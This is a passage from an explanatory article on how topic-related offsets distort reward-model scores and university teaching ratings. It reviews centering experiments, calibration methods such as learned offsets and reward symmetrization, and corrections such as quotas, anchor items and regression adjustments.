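One of the main reasons Peng and colleagues want comparable scores is that a single threshold could then identify unacceptable answers. They tested comparability on 948 answers from WildChat by measuring how often an answer that pleased its user scored higher than one that displeased a different user. Their model did better than several models trained on comparisons. But the test can't show whether scores reflect a common standard or a common bias. If users complain more about mathematics answers than about equally good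 answers on other subjects, a reward model that marks mathematics down will predict their complaints better and so do better on the test.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that a threshold set on one dataset can transfer badly to another. For five of their six reward models, a threshold that kept 30 per cent of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 46 to 60 per cent of those in HelpSteer2. Better answers might explain some of the increase, but the average human rating was only about 0.1 points higher in HelpSteer2.

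Routing systems decide which language model should answer a prompt, and only some of them cancel a topic offset. Hasanaliyev and colleagues predict the reward that each model would earn on a prompt, subtract a charge for computing cost and choose the highest result. Every candidate has the same offset, so it doesn't affect the choice. Other systems start with a cheap model and move to a more expensive one only if the first answer scores too low. A negative offset for mathematics would then send more mathematics questions to the expensive model. Users might get better mathematics answers as a result, at a higher cost to the developer.

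### Selecting answers from many prompts

Of the uses of reward-model scores, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested filtering training data most thoroughly. Their protocol, Poolwise, pools the answers to many prompts, keeps the 30 per cent with the highest scores and measures the quality of the kept answers by an outside standard. It separately measures how well the reward model ranks answers to the same prompt.

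In the main experiment, the researchers trained reward models on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four rated answers each. All the models learned the differences between answers to the same prompt, but they had different targets for each prompt's average score. One group learned the raters' actual average, a second learned the average of another prompt chosen at random, and a third had no target for the average. The researchers trained each version five times, at two model sizes, and tested it on 1,123 new prompts.

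| Target for each prompt's average | Helpfulness of kept answers, 1.7B | Pairs ranked correctly, 1.7B | Helpfulness of kept answers, 0.6B | Pairs ranked correctly, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct average | 3.345 | 75.3% | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| Another prompt's average | 3.234 | 74.7% | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| None | 3.226 | 76.1% | 3.202 | 74.2% |

Choosing at random would give an average helpfulness of 2.85, and choosing by the human ratings would give 3.81. The larger model achieved 52 per cent of that possible improvement with correct averages and 39 per cent with no target. Models with correct averages selected better sets in all five runs at both sizes. The models with no target ranked answers to the same prompt slightly better but selected worse sets, so the usual accuracy tests for reward models would have scored them higher.

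These results confirm that reward models can learn the level of raters' scores and apply it to new prompts. That level would include any topic offset as well as any real differences in quality.

The researchers repeated the comparison with models trained on 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2. At the larger size, the kept answers were 0.078 points more helpful with correct averages than with averages from another pair, 0.060 points more than with no target, and 0.180 points more than with Bradley–Terry training. Correct averages help even though HelpSteer2's between-prompt share is near zero, because two good answers have a higher average than two bad ones even when the prompt doesn't affect their quality. The average therefore teaches the model what a good answer looks like in absolute terms, which comparisons alone don't. These models also differed by up to 3 percentage points in how well they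 ranked answers to the same prompt, so the experiment isolates the effect of the averages less cleanly.

The researchers centered the scores of the six existing reward models. They had two small language models write twelve extra answers to each HelpSteer prompt, then subtracted the average score of those answers from each candidate's score. This keeps the order of the answers to each prompt but removes most of the score differences between prompts. All six models then selected worse answers, by 0.066 to 0.333 points. For the model with the largest loss, centering replaced half of the selected answers. The removed answers had an average rating of 3.31, and their replacements averaged 2.65.

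Other models also lost points. WildReward lost 0.165 points, and of the two commercial language models that the researchers used as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 lost 0.098 and Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 0.215.

Before centering, the six models fell between 0.40 and 0.53 points short of the best possible selection. Only 0.035 to 0.055 points of that came from misranking answers to the same prompt. The rest came from keeping too many answers to some prompts and too few to others. For this use, the overall level of a reward model's scores for each prompt matters far more than the within-prompt ranking that developers usually test.

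A better selection of training data should eventually produce a better policy, but the study did not detect one. The researchers filtered a pool of data twice, once with raw scores and once with centered scores. The two selections shared only about 46 per cent of their members. The researchers then trained a small language model on each selection, using two training methods. The resulting policies won 50 or 51 per cent of comparisons with the original model, and neither selection produced clearly better results.

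This result is weak evidence that the selection doesn't matter. Training hardly improved the policies, so comparing them could not show which data were better. The AI judges were also unreliable. When the two answers swapped places, one judge gave the same verdict on only 22 to 27 per cent of prompts, and the other on 8 to 12 per cent.

### Did centering remove quality or bias?

The HelpSteer results can't show that the raw scores were fair, because the ratings used to evaluate the selections may contain the same offsets. In the earlier example of two essays and two mathematics answers, selecting by raw rating keeps both essays, whose raw ratings average 3.9. Centering keeps the better essay and the better mathematics answer, whose raw ratings average 3.85. Centering therefore appears to do harm when measured by raw ratings, although it raises the average true quality from 3.9 to 4.2.

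The same problem affects the training experiment. If HelpSteer's raters disliked a topic, a reward model that learned their average ratings would train models to avoid it, and the same group of raters would then rate this as an improvement.

A test without human ratings avoids the circularity. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had language models write six answers to each prompt and measured the share of selected answers that followed all the instructions. Centering lowered that share by 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points for the six reward models, and all six losses were larger than chance would explain. The program's checks don't depend on the subject, so the differences between prompts must have contained real information about quality. Some prompts were easier than others, with all six answers passing on 218 prompts and all six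 failing on 54.

A third test gave a weaker result. It used summaries of 500 news articles and measured how much of the important content each summary contained. Centering clearly lowered selection quality for four of the six reward models, made no clear difference for one, and left ArmoRM's almost unchanged.

The IFEval result shows that centering discards useful information, but it doesn't show that the raw scores are free of bias. How high a reward model scores responses to a prompt can reflect both the difficulty of the task and an unfair offset, and centering removes both. If the difficulty matters more, centering will do harm overall even when the offset is real. IFEval tests instruction following, so it also offers little evidence about how reward models treat mathematics or history.

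### A prompt offset is not yet a topic offset

The Poolwise experiments all concern differences between prompts, and topic may account for only a small part of those differences. In HelpSteer, the prompt-level part of the human ratings has a variance of about 0.22, or a standard deviation of 0.47 points. If topic explained a tenth of that variance, the standard deviation between topics would be about 0.15 points. The rest of the variance would come from things like badly worded requests, long source texts and tasks the model couldn't do.

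Modrzejewski and Radzikowski looked for topic differences directly by splitting HelpSteer2's prompts into balanced halves by topic. The two halves' average scores differed by at most about 0.15 standard deviations for each of 17 reward models and AI judges, and by 0.04 for the human ratings. Nearly all of these differences could be due to chance.

But a split into halves can hide much larger gaps between individual topics. If each half contained ten equally common topics with unrelated offsets, the positive and negative offsets would partly cancel, and the difference between the halves would typically be 0.45 times the standard deviation of the topics' offsets. The typical difference of 0.09 would then mean that the topics' offsets had a standard deviation of 0.2. HelpSteer2 also leaves out most programming prompts because its raters weren't qualified to judge them, so the split can't show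 how reward models treat code.

The near-zero between-prompt share of variance in HelpSteer2's human ratings doesn't rule out a mathematics penalty either. Suppose 5 per cent of the prompts were about mathematics and raters took half a point off every answer to them. Given HelpSteer2's spread of ratings, this would add less than 0.01 to that share, well within the uncertainty of the estimate. Mathematics explained little of the variation in New York's student ratings for the same reason.

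## Can a correction remove topic bias without hiding real differences in quality?

If the ratings are the only evidence, a correction can't remove topic bias without also hiding real differences in quality. The simplest correction subtracts a group's average from every rating in the group, which removes any real difference in quality between groups along with the unfair offset. Centering does the same with each prompt's average, and it made reward models select worse answers in the Poolwise experiments.

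Suppose statistics teachers average 3.6 and history teachers 4.2, and that 0.3 points of the gap come from students marking statistics down for its subject and the other 0.3 from worse teaching. A department norm measures how far each teacher is above or below the department's average. Both departments then average zero, so the norm removes the real difference in teaching along with the bias.

The norm can also misjudge individuals. Without the offset, a statistics teacher rated 3.9 would have got 4.2, the same as an average history teacher:

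| Measure | Statistics teacher | History teacher | Statistics teacher's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Raw rating | 3.9 | 4.2 | −0.3 |
| Distance from department average | +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |

Suppose two topics differ in average rating by *g*, and a share *k* of that gap is bias. Raw ratings then misstate the difference in quality by *k* × *g*. Comparing each rating with its topic's norm removes the whole gap, including the real difference, so the error is (1 − *k*) × *g*. The norm is therefore more accurate if bias makes up more than half the gap, but we can't work out *k* from the ratings.

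### Norms and adjustments for student ratings

Uttl and Smibert would prefer universities not to judge teachers by student ratings. They argue that if universities do so anyway, fairness requires comparing each teacher with others who teach the same subject. That comparison can help a department choose between two statistics teachers, but it can't show whether statistics or history has the better teaching.

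Georgia Tech (2021) publishes norms of this kind. For each subject and class size, it gives a five-year average of how effective students considered their instructors.

A department norm can fail when a department teaches several kinds of course. Suppose nine psychology classes average 4.3 and the department's only statistics class gets 3.7. The department's average is 4.24, so the statistics teacher is 0.54 points below it. Uttl and Smibert warn that the penalty in such a department may be larger than under a university-wide standard. It is fairer to compare the class with statistics classes in other departments.

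Regression removes only the part of a gap that goes with factors the university has measured. IDEA's *Adjusted Scores in Student Ratings of Instruction* (2022) lists students' preparation, work habits and motivation, along with course difficulty and class size. The University of Washington uses three factors, and publishes this formula for ratings of the course as a whole:

adjusted rating = rating − (2.487 + 0.003292E − 0.143 ln(S) + 0.337G − 3.8829)

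*E* is the percentage of students who are not taking the course to meet a programme or distribution requirement, and *S* is the class size. *G* is the grade students expect relative to their other courses, from 1 (much lower) to 7 (much higher). In data from over 25,000 classes, these three factors explained 20 per cent of the variation in ratings.

The formula would add 0.62 to the rating of a statistics class of 100 students with *E* = 25 and *G* = 4, and subtract 0.16 from the rating of a history class of 25 with *E* = 100 and *G* = 5. Raw ratings of 3.7 and 4.3 would become 4.32 and 4.14. The formula can therefore reverse a large gap between subjects even though it has no term for subject. Real adjustments can be smaller. In the University of Washington's *Course Summary Report* (2020), an algorithms course's combined rating rose from 4.5 to 4.8.

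Whether the adjustment is fair depends on why the factors affect ratings. The university adjusts for grades because two of its researchers found evidence that lenient grading raises ratings. *Leveling the Playing Field* (McPherson and Jewell, 2007) also found that grade inflation could raise scores. But if grades and ratings rise together because students learned more, which the university acknowledges is possible, the formula penalizes their teachers.

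Whether to correct a rating also depends on what it is used for. Large classes may really be worse to learn in, which isn't the teacher's fault. A dean judging the teacher therefore has reason to adjust for class size, but a student choosing a course does not.

Adjustments can change many teachers' rankings. Linask and Monks (2018), in *Measuring Faculty Teaching Effectiveness Using Conditional Fixed Effects*, studied 48 teachers at one American school across 1,928 classes in 88 courses. They estimated a constant for each teacher after adjusting for the course, students' prior interest, whether the course was compulsory and other factors. More than half the teachers moved to a different quarter of the ranking. On one of the two questions, almost a third crossed the median.

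An earlier study by McPherson found much smaller changes, but it analysed introductory and advanced courses separately and did not adjust for prior interest. Neither result shows that the adjusted ranking is more accurate, because neither study checked it against how much students learned.

Adjusting for the course itself works only if teachers switch between courses. If one person teaches all the econometrics classes and nothing else, we can't tell from the ratings whether the course is unpopular or the teacher is weak. Linask and Monks also point out that someone may teach an advanced elective well and an introductory course badly, which a single constant per teacher can't capture.

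Universities could supplement ratings with classroom observation, repeated student feedback and portfolios of teaching materials, a proposal that Linask and Monks cite. This evidence could reveal weak teaching that a norm hides, though observers who know only one department may apply its standards. Students' results in later courses would depend less on opinion, but comparing them requires assigning students to classes at random, which Linask and Monks note few universities do.

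### When the order of the biases is known

*Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations* proposes a correction for ratings that depend on students' grades. It doesn't require the size of the bias, only its order. The model is:

rating = course quality + student's bias + noise

The university assumes that a student with a higher grade is at least as generously biased as one with a lower grade, including across courses. The method then chooses the course qualities and biases that respect this order and minimise:

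sum of (rating − quality − bias)² + λ × sum of bias²

A very large λ forces the biases to zero, and the estimated qualities are then just the average ratings. With λ = 0, the method attributes as much as the order allows to bias. Here is a small example:

| Course | Students' grades | Their ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 60, 61, 62, 90 | 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.25 |
| History | 63, 91, 92, 93 | 3, 4, 4, 4 | 3.75 |

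If each course's average rating were its true quality, the statistics student with a grade of 62 would have a bias of −0.25, and the history student with a grade of 63 would have a bias of −0.75. This would violate the assumption that students with higher grades rate more generously. With λ = 0, the method gives both courses a quality of 3.5.

The method chooses λ by holding back about half of each course's ratings and testing which value predicts them best. It estimates the missing biases from students with neighbouring grades.

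The researchers tested the method on real grades from ten sections of a business statistics course at Indiana University, with about 50 students each. They simulated the ratings, so they knew the true qualities. The method beat the ordinary average when bias was considerable, and worked best with all 13 grade levels. With only pass and fail grades, its errors grew as the bias increased. The simulated biases followed the order the method assumes, so the test doesn't show that real students' biases do.

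To use the method, a university would have to link each rating to a grade, which is difficult with anonymous forms. The method also can't detect a dislike of statistics that all students share regardless of grade, so it would treat the resulting lower ratings as a sign of lower-quality teaching.

A university might instead assume that every statistics student is harsher than every history student. This assumption can turn noise into an apparent difference in quality. Suppose two students in each course give ratings of 3 and 4, and none of them is biased. Under the assumed order, the more generous statistics student can be no more generous than the harsher history student, so with λ = 0 the method would rate statistics 4 and history 3. In the paper's simulations, this kind of order also caused large errors when there were many courses and no bias. The researchers recommend checking the order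 separately and using the method alongside ordinary averages.

### Corrections to reward-model scores

Corrections for reward models need similar assumptions. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) treat a reward as true quality plus a bias that depends on one trait of the answer, such as its length. They estimate the bias from the average reward of answers similar in that trait, then subtract it. Correcting for length raised the benchmark scores of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points.

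The method assumes that true quality doesn't depend on the trait on average. For topic, this would mean a chatbot's answers are equally good on every topic. If they aren't, the correction removes the real difference along with the bias. The correction also wouldn't change which of two answers to the same prompt wins.

In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to match human preferences while minimising the information its scores carry about a biased attribute. Applied to topic, this method would push the whole distribution of scores, not just the average, to be the same on every topic. That could remove real differences in quality along with the bias. Corrections for length have already had a similar problem. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier ones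 made reward models less accurate because they neglected the legitimate influence of length.

#### Subtracting a learned offset

*Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem the researchers noticed in commercial products, where language models tended after training to write in one format, whatever the prompt requested. They attribute this to offsets that reward models learn for particular kinds of prompt and their usual answer format. If technical articles have a high offset, one may outscore an advertisement even when the user asked for an advertisement.

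Their method adds a small layer that reads the prompt and predicts the average score of its answers, *C(x)*. The reward model and this layer train together:

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + η × [(r(x, chosen) − C(x))² + (r(x, rejected) − C(x))²]

corrected reward = r(x, y) − C(x)

The subtraction takes the same amount from every answer to a prompt, so it changes only offsets. The extra loss term also changes the differences between answers. When *C(x)* lies midway between the two scores, the bracket equals half the squared gap between them. With η = 0.05, the value that Wang and colleagues used, the combined loss is lowest when an answer that raters always prefer leads by about 2.1. Under the Bradley–Terry loss alone, a larger lead would always lower the loss.

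The researchers built a dataset of 50,000 prompts and answers in 20 formats. One prompt was a request for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. The standard reward model scored a technical article higher (−3.01) than an advertisement (−3.15). The corrected version reversed the order, scoring the article −5.76 and the advertisement −4.19. The subtraction can't have caused this reversal, so training must have.

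The average scores for different formats also moved closer together. But the method assumes that these averages should be similar, so this doesn't show that the new scores were fairer.

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on general conversations and used them to train Llama-2-7b, a small language model. The results were mixed:

| Test | Standard training | With learned offset |
|---|---|---|
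| Language model: general knowledge (MMLU) | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Language model: reading (DROP) | 29.5 | 31.6 |
| Language model: difficult reasoning (BBH) | 31.7 | 31.0 |
| Language model: truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 36.6 | 38.5 |
| Language model: conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 3.09 | 2.98 |
| Reward model: ordinary chat | 89.7 | 74.0 |
| Reward model: difficult chat | 41.9 | 34.4 |
| Reward model: reasoning | 52.2 | 55.4 |

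A version that also corrected for length scored 3.67 on the conversation test, compared with 3.12 for an existing length correction alone. The combination may be useful, but the learned offset by itself made the reward model much worse at judging chat. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the added constraint reduces accuracy.

#### Averaging over matched prompts

Reward symmetrization, one of several methods that Demir and colleagues tested, scores each answer under two prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention:

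symmetrized reward = ½ × [r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))]

Here *x′* is the matched prompt, and τ swaps the demographic words in the answer, for example changing "she" to "he".

The researchers first scored identical answers under both prompts. The reward model gave about 0.24 points more when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. GRPO cancels that constant difference, but answers also scored higher under the prompt they were written for, by 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. Symmetrization targets this interaction by rewarding answers that score well under both prompts.

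Demir and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on pairs of prompts that should get the same answer, averaging each answer's reward under the two prompts. AI judges found fewer stereotypes and fewer differences in tone and substance in its answers than in those of a model trained with ordinary GRPO. However, their model added whole paragraphs of unrequested commentary on race or gender, perhaps because the reward model scored such commentary highly under both prompts. Averaging also doesn't penalise disagreement between the two scores. An answer that scores 10 and 2 averages 6, so it beats one that scores 5 under both.

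Outside GRPO, symmetrization would also even out the offsets of two matched prompts, because answers to either prompt would get the average of the two. Differences in offset between unrelated prompts would remain.

The method avoids hiding legitimate differences because it uses information from outside the scores. The researchers had AI models sort 2,582 prompt pairs by whether their answers should match, following a policy developed with experts. The answers should match in 1,737 pairs and differ in 379, and either was acceptable in the other 466. In a further experiment, the researchers trained on the pairs that should match and the pairs that should differ, but applied the correction only to those that should match. The quality of answers that should differ stayed close to its starting level.

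Topics are harder to match than demographic details, because swapping words can't turn a good history answer into a good mathematics answer. A developer could pair a percentage problem about exam marks with the same problem about election results. Symmetrization could then reduce the effect of the setting on a reward model's scores, but not the effect of the mathematics.

### Preventing the bias when collecting labels

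When raters compare two answers to the same prompt, a topic bias that shifts both ratings equally doesn't affect the label. But the label also doesn't show whether either answer is good enough, and it can still be biased if the topic affects how raters judge one answer more than the other.

If each rater scores answers on all topics, differences in how harshly raters score won't look like topic effects. This would not remove a dislike of mathematics that all raters share, and raters without mathematical training may struggle to tell good mathematical answers from bad ones.

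A compromise is to let specialists judge their own topics and have everyone also rate a shared set of general answers. If mathematicians average 3.5 on that set and other raters average 4.0, the developer can add 0.5 to the mathematicians' ratings. This correction assumes that mathematicians are as strict about general answers as they are about mathematics.

#### Quotas

A developer who filters training data can keep a fixed share of answers on each topic, such as the best 30 per cent. This prevents both an offset in a topic's scores and a real difference in quality from changing the share kept. Suppose the scores are accurate, quality follows a bell curve, and mathematics answers are half a standard deviation worse than others. A single cut-off that 30 per cent of other answers pass would keep about 15 per cent of mathematics answers. A fixed share would keep 30 per cent of them, and about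 half of those would be worse than every answer kept on other topics.

The developer may accept this because the policy needs examples of mathematics. A quota also keeps useful differences between prompts on the same topic. If topic explains only a tenth of the variation between prompts, a quota should discard far less information than centering every prompt.

#### Answers of known quality

Anchor items are answers whose quality the developer already knows. Suppose mathematics answers average 3.6 and essays 4.2, the same gap as between the two departments. The developer adds answers that experts judged to be worth 4.0 in both subjects, and raters give them 3.7 in mathematics and 4.0 for essays. The raters therefore score mathematics 0.3 points too low. Adding 0.3 to the mathematics ratings raises their average to 3.9 and leaves the real 0.3-point difference between the subjects.

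With 200 independent anchor ratings per topic and a standard deviation of 1, the 95 per cent confidence interval for this offset would run from about −0.5 to −0.1. The developer should also spread the anchors over many prompts to keep the ratings close to independent.

Anchor answers of different known quality can show whether topic bias varies with quality. If mathematics answers worth 2 and 4 get ratings of 2.6 and 3.4, the ratings differ by only 40 per cent of the true difference, and adding a constant to both won't change that.

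It is hard to measure the quality of the anchors on a common scale. A program can check an equation, but it can't determine whether a correct proof is as good as a fine essay. Experts in the two subjects may have different standards or share the raters' dislike of mathematics. The experiment described earlier, in which some raters learn which answers are correct, would help check for this.

Universities have no obvious anchor items. The closest equivalent is a teacher who teaches two subjects, assuming they teach both equally well.

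### Matching the correction to the use

| Use of the ratings or scores | Main problem | Suitable correction |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between answers to one prompt, or training with GRPO | Interactions | Qualified raters, and symmetrization where prompts can be matched |
| Filtering answers from many prompts | Offsets and interactions | Anchor items, or quotas if each topic needs a fixed share |
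| Applying one quality threshold to every topic | Offsets and interactions | Anchor items on every topic |
| Comparing teachers of one subject | Differences between their classes | Same-subject norms, with cautious regression adjustment |
| Comparing teaching in different subjects | Offsets mixed with real differences | Evidence of learning, and teachers who work in both subjects |

A developer should score the anchor answers with the trained reward model as well as with human raters, because correcting the labels wouldn't remove offsets that came from sources other than the labels.
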